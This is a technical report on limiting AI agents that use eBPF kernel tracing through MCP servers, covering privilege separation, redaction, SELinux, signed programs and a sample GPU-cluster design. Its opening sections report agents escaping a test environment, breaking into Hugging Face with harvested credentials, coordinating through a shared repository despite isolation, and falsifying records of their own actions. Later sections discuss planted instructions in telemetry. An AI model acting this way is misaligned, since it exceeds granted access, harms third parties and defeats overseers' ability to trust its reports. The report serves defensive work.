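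At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on 41 production workers and gained administrator-level access to a Kubernetes cluster. They also downloaded four private code repositories. They obtained some of their credentials from the environment variables of a Hugging Face process, the same kind of data that a one-word change to a tracing script can expose.

Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 exchanged messages and about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records, so some details are uncertain.

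Tracing tools don't appear to have played a part in any of these cases. Anthropic describes the use of `/proc` and process memory, not eBPF or a tracing server. OpenAI says its agents reached the internet through flaws in a shared software repository, and gained access to Hugging Face through exposed credentials and flaws in the company's own systems. The reports are therefore evidence of what agents may attempt when blocked, but not of how much tracing would add to the risk. Tracing could help an agent find more credentials by giving it access to the memory of programs running under every account on the host.

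METR's findings also help explain why operators want a record that the agent doesn't control. In about 7% of the evaluated transcripts, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions, though only on a small scale. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but the agents communicated through a shared repository. A trace of the whole host could similarly let agents in separate containers communicate, since one agent could choose file names and program arguments that another would read in the trace.

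## Ways to limit what the agent can do and see

An administrator can limit a tracing agent at four points: the process that records events, the server that answers the agent's queries, the text that reaches the model, and the kernel. Each control helps with only some of the four risks covered so far (misused privileges, disclosure, instructions hidden in telemetry, and effects outside the agent's own environment), so a deployment needs several controls.

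### Separating the collector from the query server

In the most useful arrangement, the collector has the tracing capabilities but accepts no requests from the agent. It writes events to a database. A separate MCP server runs under an ordinary account, reads the database and answers the agent's queries. Ingero's current version broadly follows this pattern.

Separating the collector from the MCP server greatly reduces the risk of misused privileges. An agent misled by planted text, or an intruder who takes over the MCP server, cannot load a new probe or stop another user's program. But this works only if data flows one way, from the collector to the server. If the server can tell the collector to trace a process the agent chooses, the collector becomes a confused deputy, just as a single server running as root would.

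The MCP server's account should be able to read recordings but not change them. This is awkward with some databases, because a program reading a database that is still in use may need to write to files in the same folder. The collector can avoid this by copying each finished recording to a second folder, where the MCP server has read-only access.

The recordings are just as revealing as before, and an engineer may have to make another if the fault is somewhere unexpected.

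### Prepared programs, probe lists and time limits

If the agent needs live tracing, giving it prepared programs is safer than letting it write its own scripts, because an expert can review each program once, without the time pressure of an outage. The review has to cover what the program collects, since even a well-written program can capture decrypted web traffic.

A list of permitted probes offers less protection, because it limits where a script attaches but not what the script reads there. An administrator can close this gap by fixing the action as well as the probe, as in this bpftrace template:

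```
tracepoint:syscalls:sys_enter_execve /uid == 1007/ {
  @[str(args.filename)] = count();
}
```

The script counts the programs that account 1007 tries to start, grouped by path. The server fills in the account number after checking that it belongs to the person asking. The agent can't switch to another account or change the script to print environment variables.

A dry run can catch some mistakes before a script reaches a busy machine. The simplest kind compiles the script without attaching it, which shows that the script is valid but not how often its probe will fire. An engineer can find that out by running the script briefly on a test machine with a similar workload and made-up data.

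A time limit on each tracing run limits the load on the machine and the amount of data collected, but an agent can start one run after another, so the server must also limit total tracing time. A limit of five minutes in any hour would keep tracing to about 8% of the time.

### Reducing the data before the model reads it

Redaction removes sensitive text or replaces it with placeholders, and aggregation replaces individual events with totals. Both reduce disclosure. Placeholders can also block instructions hidden in telemetry, as they did in Pasquini and colleagues' tests.

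It is best to redact as early as possible. If the collector drops program arguments before it saves an event, the `mysqldump` password from the earlier example never reaches the database, the chat log or the model's provider. If the agent's application redacts it instead, the password is already in the database and in the MCP server's reply.

Keeping only a short list of approved fields is more reliable than searching for secrets to remove. A filter that looks for `--password=` would catch `--password=heron-lake-42` but miss `-pheron-lake-42`, MySQL's short form of the same option. An administrator could instead keep only the program's path, process number, time and return code. The agent would then lose some useful details, such as which folder a backup is copying.

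Totals can also reveal what one person did if the agent can choose how the data is grouped. Suppose an agent asks how many times any account looked up a clinic's website one morning, then asks again with Maria's account left out. If the answers are one and zero, Maria made the lookup. A server can prevent this by offering only fixed groups and withholding totals for groups with very few people.

### Running the model locally

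If the organisation runs the model on its own machines, tool results don't have to go to an outside provider. This removes one route for disclosure, but the agent's application may still save a password in a chat log, and a support worker can still ask the agent about a colleague's lookups.

A local model may also be easier to mislead. In Shah's tests, Llama 3.3 70B, which organisations can run themselves, followed planted commands far more often than the Claude models did. Newer open models may do better, so an administrator should plant harmless commands in telemetry and test whether the chosen model follows them.

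The model should not share a GPU with the jobs it investigates. Ding and colleagues recovered text from a language model's GPU activity, so a customer on the same GPU might be able to learn something about the model's conversation.

### Identifying callers and recording their calls

A login lets the server apply different rules to different people, but only if each person has separate credentials and the server checks every request against that person's permissions. The server can get a list of jobs and their owners from the cluster's scheduler, then refuse a user's questions about other people's jobs. These checks don't help when planted text misleads an authorised user's agent, because the agent's requests carry that user's valid credentials.

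A log of tool calls helps an administrator find out afterwards what the agent requested. It should include the person, the tool, the arguments, the time and the number of rows returned. If it also stores full results, it becomes another copy of the sensitive data. The log should be stored on a machine where neither the agent nor the MCP server can edit old entries. METR found that agents sometimes falsified their own records, which is a good reason not to rely on the agent's account.

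### Giving the agent its own virtual machine

A virtual machine has its own kernel, so a probe loaded inside it normally picks up only events from that machine. An agent can have root there and experiment freely with a copy of a faulty program. Attacks on online services by He et al. support this approach, because escaping a container did not let the attackers reach other customers when each had a separate virtual machine.

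The same virtual machine boundary hides the cause of a delay if it comes from another customer's job on the physical host. It also doesn't restrict network access or the use of credentials inside the machine, as OpenAI's agents showed when they got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The boundary is even weaker for GPUs. Zhang and colleagues measured another customer's GPU traffic from a separate virtual machine.

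### Whether a person can judge a kernel script

Human approval can stop a harmful call before it runs, provided that the reviewer understands it. This script counts file reads by program:

```
kprobe:vfs_read { @[comm] = count(); }
```

An engineer who knows bpftrace can tell from the script that it collects no file contents, but not how often `vfs_read` runs on this machine, which could be a few hundred times a second or several hundred thousand. Other scripts require more specialised knowledge, such as which argument of an encryption library's function holds the message. Compiled programs are harder still to review, because the approval window may show only a file name or a long block of encoded text.

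The server can make review easier by listing the probe, the fields it reads, the accounts it affects, its duration and the number of events in a trial run. Ordinary code should produce this list, because planted text might lead the model to misdescribe its own script.

Frequent requests also make approval less reliable. Kim and colleagues did not test whether people refuse when they should. Approval is most useful for rare, consequential steps, such as adding a new program to the prepared set. Fixed limits are a better control for routine queries.

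### Controls in the kernel

#### BPF tokens

A BPF token lets a container use part of eBPF without holding capabilities on the whole host. An administrator mounts a BPF file system for the container and sets which `bpf` commands, map types, program types and attachment types the container may use. A process in the container creates a token from this file system and presents it with each request. The process still needs the relevant capabilities, but only within the container's own user namespace.

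BPF tokens, available since Linux 6.9, suit a collector in a trusted container better than an agent that writes its own BPF programs, because a token that allows tracing can't limit which processes those programs observe. The kernel also creates tokens only inside a separate user namespace, so they don't help an MCP server that runs directly on the host.

#### Security-module rules

Linux security modules add their own checks at fixed points in the kernel, called hooks. SELinux, which several major distributions turn on by default, has separate permissions for loading eBPF programs, running them, and creating, reading and writing maps. An administrator can allow only the collector's service to load programs, which blocks even root processes if the SELinux policy restricts them. AppArmor, the other common module, can deny the capabilities but doesn't distinguish between these operations.

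Administrators can also write such rules as eBPF programs. According to Cloudflare's *Live-patching security vulnerabilities inside the Linux kernel with eBPF Linux Security Module*, this method arrived in Linux 5.7. Cloudflare used it to restrict a system call that attackers often misuse, without changing the kernel's source code. A rule attached to the hook for loading programs can limit who may trace. However, someone who takes over an approved collector still gets its permissions.

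#### Signed eBPF programs

A digital signature shows that the holder of a private key signed a file and that nobody has changed it since. Linux added support for signed eBPF programs in version 6.18, at the end of 2025. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the kernel does not require signatures. If a program has one, the kernel checks it and records the result. A security module can then use that result to accept or refuse the program. The capability checks and the verifier still apply.

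The kernel also needs a set of trusted keys. Kernel developer Daniel Borkmann has written a patch that adds a keyring, a protected list of keys, solely for eBPF. By default the keyring is empty and sealed at startup, so an administrator has to choose a boot option before adding a key.

Signing works well for prepared programs, which a developer can sign in advance. It is difficult to combine with bpftrace, which builds a new program for each script. Slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference describe a workaround in which a trusted loading tool holds its own key and signs programs on the spot. If that tool accepted scripts from an agent, it would sign whatever the agent wrote, and the signature would no longer show that anyone had reviewed the program.

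### Shirudo and programs that agents write

On 23 November 2026, Cisco and OpenAI announced Shirudo, an open-source system for protecting Linux machines until their owners can install a proper fix. According to OpenAI, agents can investigate a vulnerability, write a small program called a shield that blocks the attack, and test it against exploits and normal work. An operator then approves the shield. Shirudo lets agents help write code for the kernel, and has the strictest rules of any system in this section about what the kernel may load.

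The conference slides *shirudo* (Fastabend, Borkmann and Mutsuzaki) explain how those rules work. Early in startup, Shirudo loads a security program that checks every `bpf` system call, including those from root. From then on, eBPF code must come through a signed loader. The security program also labels Shirudo's files and denies other software access to them. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip, keeps a running measurement of every shield the machine loads or removes. If the measurement doesn't match the expected history, Shirudo refuses the next operation.

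According to *Shirudo* (Bisi, 2026), machines fetch signed shields from a registry, and no program has to listen for incoming connections. An agent that can write a shield therefore still needs a valid signature to install it.

#### What the signature establishes

A valid signature shows that someone with the operator's key signed the shield and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the shield blocks the attack, leaves legitimate requests alone or has been read by a person. Cybersecurity360's *Shirudo di OpenAI e Cisco* reports that the project's own threat model distinguishes origin from correctness in this way. The threat model excludes stolen signing keys, compromised operator computers and mistakes by authorised signers.

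Much of the protection therefore depends on where the key is stored. Cybersecurity360 found that the documentation puts it in a file on the operator's computer, and that Shirudo refuses to use the file unless its permissions are restrictive. But an agent running under the operator's account could normally read that file, just as a coding agent could read the password MCPtrace keeps in `.env`. Cybersecurity360 found no mention of special hardware for the key, a requirement that two people approve a shield, or rules about whether an agent may sign.

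OpenAI says security teams decide what to deploy, but Isovalent, the Cisco company behind much of the work, says deployment can be more or less autonomous. Cybersecurity360 found no approval step apart from the signature, so an organisation that wants a person to decide what is deployed has to keep the signing key away from the agent.

Even a correct program can cause harm if software attaches it in the wrong place. According to Fastabend and colleagues, the kernel's signed loader currently loads a program and then hands it back to ordinary software, so the signature does not yet cover attachment, though they plan to include it. Removing a bad shield is also awkward. Cybersecurity360 reports that root can restore an older version, and that withdrawing a single package means revoking the key that signed it.

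#### How well the shields work

Fastabend and colleagues had language models write detectors, which only report attempted attacks, for 489 serious vulnerabilities that the team could reproduce. Of these detectors, 317 loaded and passed the team's tests, 34 failed because the verifier rejected them, and 89 failed because the machine lacked the relevant kernel module.

At the time of the presentation, this work had produced only 30 mitigations verified to block an attack. The developers don't yet know how many more of the 317 they can convert. Often a mitigation has to block more than the faulty code, which increases the side effects. For a flaw called CopyFail, the shield stops programs from creating a type of socket that gives them a local channel to the kernel's cryptography code, although the fault lies much deeper in the kernel. According to the slides, deciding whether such a broad block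 is worthwhile "requires human judgment". *Shielding running kernels against exploits with BPF*, an LWN article on Fastabend's earlier work, adds that the technique needs more kernel hooks to be fully effective.

The best-known demonstration used a different kind of shield, a check for Java's Base64 decoder written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The check blocked an attack on a running copy of the search program Elasticsearch. The attack used Java4Shell, a flaw that OpenJDK fixed on 17 November. GitLab's *Java4Shell* (2026) gives the simple alternative of turning off the faulty feature, but unlike the shield, this requires restarting every Java process.

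According to Linuxiac's *Cisco and OpenAI Unveil Shirudo, an eBPF-Based Linux Security Platform* (2026), the shield changed Java's own code inside the program. Bisi notes that Shirudo checks Java shields outside the kernel. The test is therefore evidence that an agent can write a useful temporary fix for an application, but it provides little evidence about the safety of agent-written kernel programs. Help Net Security's *Linux patches can take weeks, and OpenAI and Cisco built Shirudo* (2026) adds that the tool's builders ran the test and set its conditions.

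#### Speed against review

The argument for Shirudo is that delays in protecting machines are also dangerous. Fastabend and colleagues cite a company that needed 26 to 30 hours to protect all its machines against CopyFail with eBPF, and they want to cut such delays to well under a day. An agent can draft a shield quickly, and operators can first run it in a mode that only reports what it would block.

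Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher at Expel, sees great potential in eBPF for blocking attacks but doubts that agents should write rules that affect the kernel, according to TecnoAndroid's *Shirudo, il tool open source di OpenAI e Cisco che protegge Linux*. His concern matters most when time is short. If a company wants protection within an hour, the reviewer has less than an hour to notice that a shield also blocks the payment system. The reporting mode helps only if normal traffic during that hour includes the requests the shield would wrongly block.

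#### Using Shirudo with a tracing agent

Shirudo's rule on signed loaders would also restrict the tracing servers described earlier. ebpf-mcp could not load an agent's unsigned program, and MCPtrace could not run an agent's script through an ordinary copy of bpftrace, even as root. This would be a very strong control against agents loading kernel code.

It would also block useful tools. *Cisco and OpenAI Launch Shirudo for Linux Runtime Security* (Cruzado) reports that the networking software Cilium won't start on a machine where Shirudo enforces its rules, and that the monitoring tools Tetragon and Falco can't load their eBPF programs. A collector such as Ingero's would probably need signed versions of its programs too.

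Few organisations can use Shirudo in production yet. It is listed as a pre-release in its repository, according to Cybersecurity360, and it requires a TPM 2.0 chip and a development kernel with unreleased changes. For now, it is best suited to test machines, and SELinux rules are a more practical way to restrict who can load eBPF programs.

### What official guidance requires

The MCP specification requires servers to check inputs, control access to their tools and limit how often clients call them. It recommends that the agent's application show users a tool's inputs before calling it, set time limits on calls and log them. Login is optional, but a server that uses the protocol's login scheme must accept only access tokens issued for it and must not pass them to other services. The specification has no stricter category for tools that run as root, so developers have to decide which recommendations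 to make compulsory.

US federal agencies have firmer obligations under SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls published by NIST, the US standards institute. For systems whose failure could cause serious harm, it requires agencies to give users, and processes acting for them, only the access they need, to log the use of privileged functions, and to prevent unprivileged users from running those functions. An agent counts as a process acting for a user, so a server that runs any caller's script as root would be hard to reconcile with these rules.

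Two US security agencies, the NSA and CISA, have published relevant advice, though it does not bind private companies. Their *Kubernetes Hardening Guide* (2022) recommends avoiding privileged containers and restricting traffic between pods. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), which they wrote with foreign partner agencies, recommends running models in hardened containers or virtual machines. It predates MCP, so it does not cover the separate server that holds a tracing agent's privileges. An administrator has to apply the same advice to that server too.

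### Controls compared with the four risks

In the table, "tests" means researchers measured an effect, though never with an agent that used kernel tracing. "Reasoning" means the entry follows from how the control works.

| Control | Misused privileges | Disclosure | Hidden instructions | Effects outside the agent's environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate collector and query server | Reduces (reasoning) | Little effect (reasoning) | Limits the damage (reasoning) | Reduces (reasoning) |
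| Prepared programs | Reduces (reasoning) | Depends on what they collect (reasoning) | Limits the damage (reasoning) | Reduces (reasoning) |
| Probe lists and time limits | Reduces (reasoning) | Reduces somewhat (reasoning) | Limits the damage (reasoning) | Limits extra load (reasoning) |
| Redaction with placeholders | Little effect (reasoning) | Reduces (reasoning) | Reduces (tests by Pasquini and colleagues) | Little effect (reasoning) |
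| Local model | Little effect (reasoning) | Removes the provider's copy (reasoning) | Can make it worse (tests by Shah) | Little effect (reasoning) |
| Login and call log | Reduces (reasoning) | Reduces (reasoning) | Log helps detection (tests by King and colleagues) | Helps an investigation (reasoning) |
| Virtual machine | Limits the damage (reasoning) | Reduces on the host (reasoning); GPU leaks remain (tests by Zhang and colleagues) | Limits the damage (reasoning) | Reduces (tests by He and colleagues) |
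| Human approval | Reduces (reasoning) | Reduces (reasoning) | Reduces if the person refuses (tests by Kim and colleagues) | Reduces (reasoning) |
| BPF tokens | Reduces (reasoning) | Little effect once tracing is allowed (reasoning) | Limits the damage (reasoning) | Reduces somewhat (reasoning) |
| Signing and security-module rules | Reduces (reasoning) | Little effect on approved programs (reasoning) | Limits the damage (reasoning) | Reduces (reasoning) |

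### A deployment for a shared GPU cluster

Suppose several research teams share a cluster of GPU servers, and `dana` supports one team. The teams want an agent that can explain why a job is slow without letting any team inspect another's work. The following design uses existing software features, though an administrator would need to test the combination before relying on it.

#### Accounts and capabilities

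| Part | Account and location | Privileges | Access to data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collector | `gpu-collect`, on each GPU server | CAP_BPF and CAP_PERFMON | Writes raw events |
| Filter | `gpu-filter`, on each GPU server | No capabilities | Reads raw events, writes approved totals |
| MCP server | `gpu-query`, in a separate virtual machine | No capabilities | Reads approved totals only |
| Agent's application | `dana`, in another virtual machine | No capabilities and no login on the GPU servers | Sends permitted queries |
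| Model | Its own account, on a GPU outside the shared cluster | No capabilities | Reads the conversation |

The collector runs a fixed set of programs and accepts no network connections. If it also needs to read the kernel's tracing directory, which normally only root can open, the administrator can grant that permission instead of running the whole collector as root. An SELinux rule lets only the collector's service and one administrator's account load eBPF programs. Kernel lockdown in integrity mode prevents those programs from writing to user-space memory.

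The cluster's scheduler places each job in its own control group. The collector records the group's number, which comes from the kernel, so a user can't disguise a job by changing its process name. The filter uses this number to match events with jobs and their owners. It drops program arguments, environment variables, file names and Python function names.

#### Permitted queries

The MCP server requires each user to log in and offers four tools. It checks that the job in each request belongs to the caller's team.

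- `gpu_summary` gives a job's average GPU utilisation and memory use for each minute. It leaves out power and temperature, which can include the effects of other customers' work on a divided GPU.
- `cuda_delays` gives the number of CUDA calls of each type, with their median, 99th-percentile and longest durations.
- `processor_waits` gives the time that the job's threads spent waiting, divided into waits caused by the same job, other jobs and the operating system.
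- `failed_calls` counts failed system calls by type and error code.

The server has no tool for SQL or bpftrace. It allows each user 60 calls an hour and returns no more than 200 rows per call. The administrator can change these limits after seeing how many calls a normal investigation takes.

Suppose `dana` asks why job 4711 slowed down at three in the morning. The agent finds that GPU utilisation fell from 90% to 20%, and that the job's threads spent 40 seconds of each minute waiting for a processor, mostly because of other jobs. It can report that another team's work probably caused the delay, but it can't name the team or the program. `dana` has to ask the cluster's administrator for those names, because the administrator can see both jobs.

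#### Retention

| Data | Kept for | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Raw events | 72 hours | An engineer can still examine a Friday night fault on Monday |
| Approved totals | 14 days | Users can compare a slow job with last week's run |
| Agent conversations | 14 days | Conversations contain the same totals |
| Tool-call log, without results | 90 days | Misuse may come to light weeks later |

A scheduled task has to delete the raw events by age, because Ingero's own limit depends on the size of the database. Backups should leave out the raw events, or old copies will outlast the 72 hours.

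#### When the permitted queries aren't enough

Some faults will need a new probe. The agent can draft a bpftrace script, but it has no tool for running one. An administrator who knows bpftrace reads the draft, tries it on a test server and then runs it on the affected machine for at most 30 seconds. They run it from the administrator's account that the SELinux rule allows to load programs. The output goes through the filter before it reaches the agent. If the script is useful, the administrator can add it to the collector's fixed set. Otherwise, they use `bpftool` to check that none of it is still loaded.
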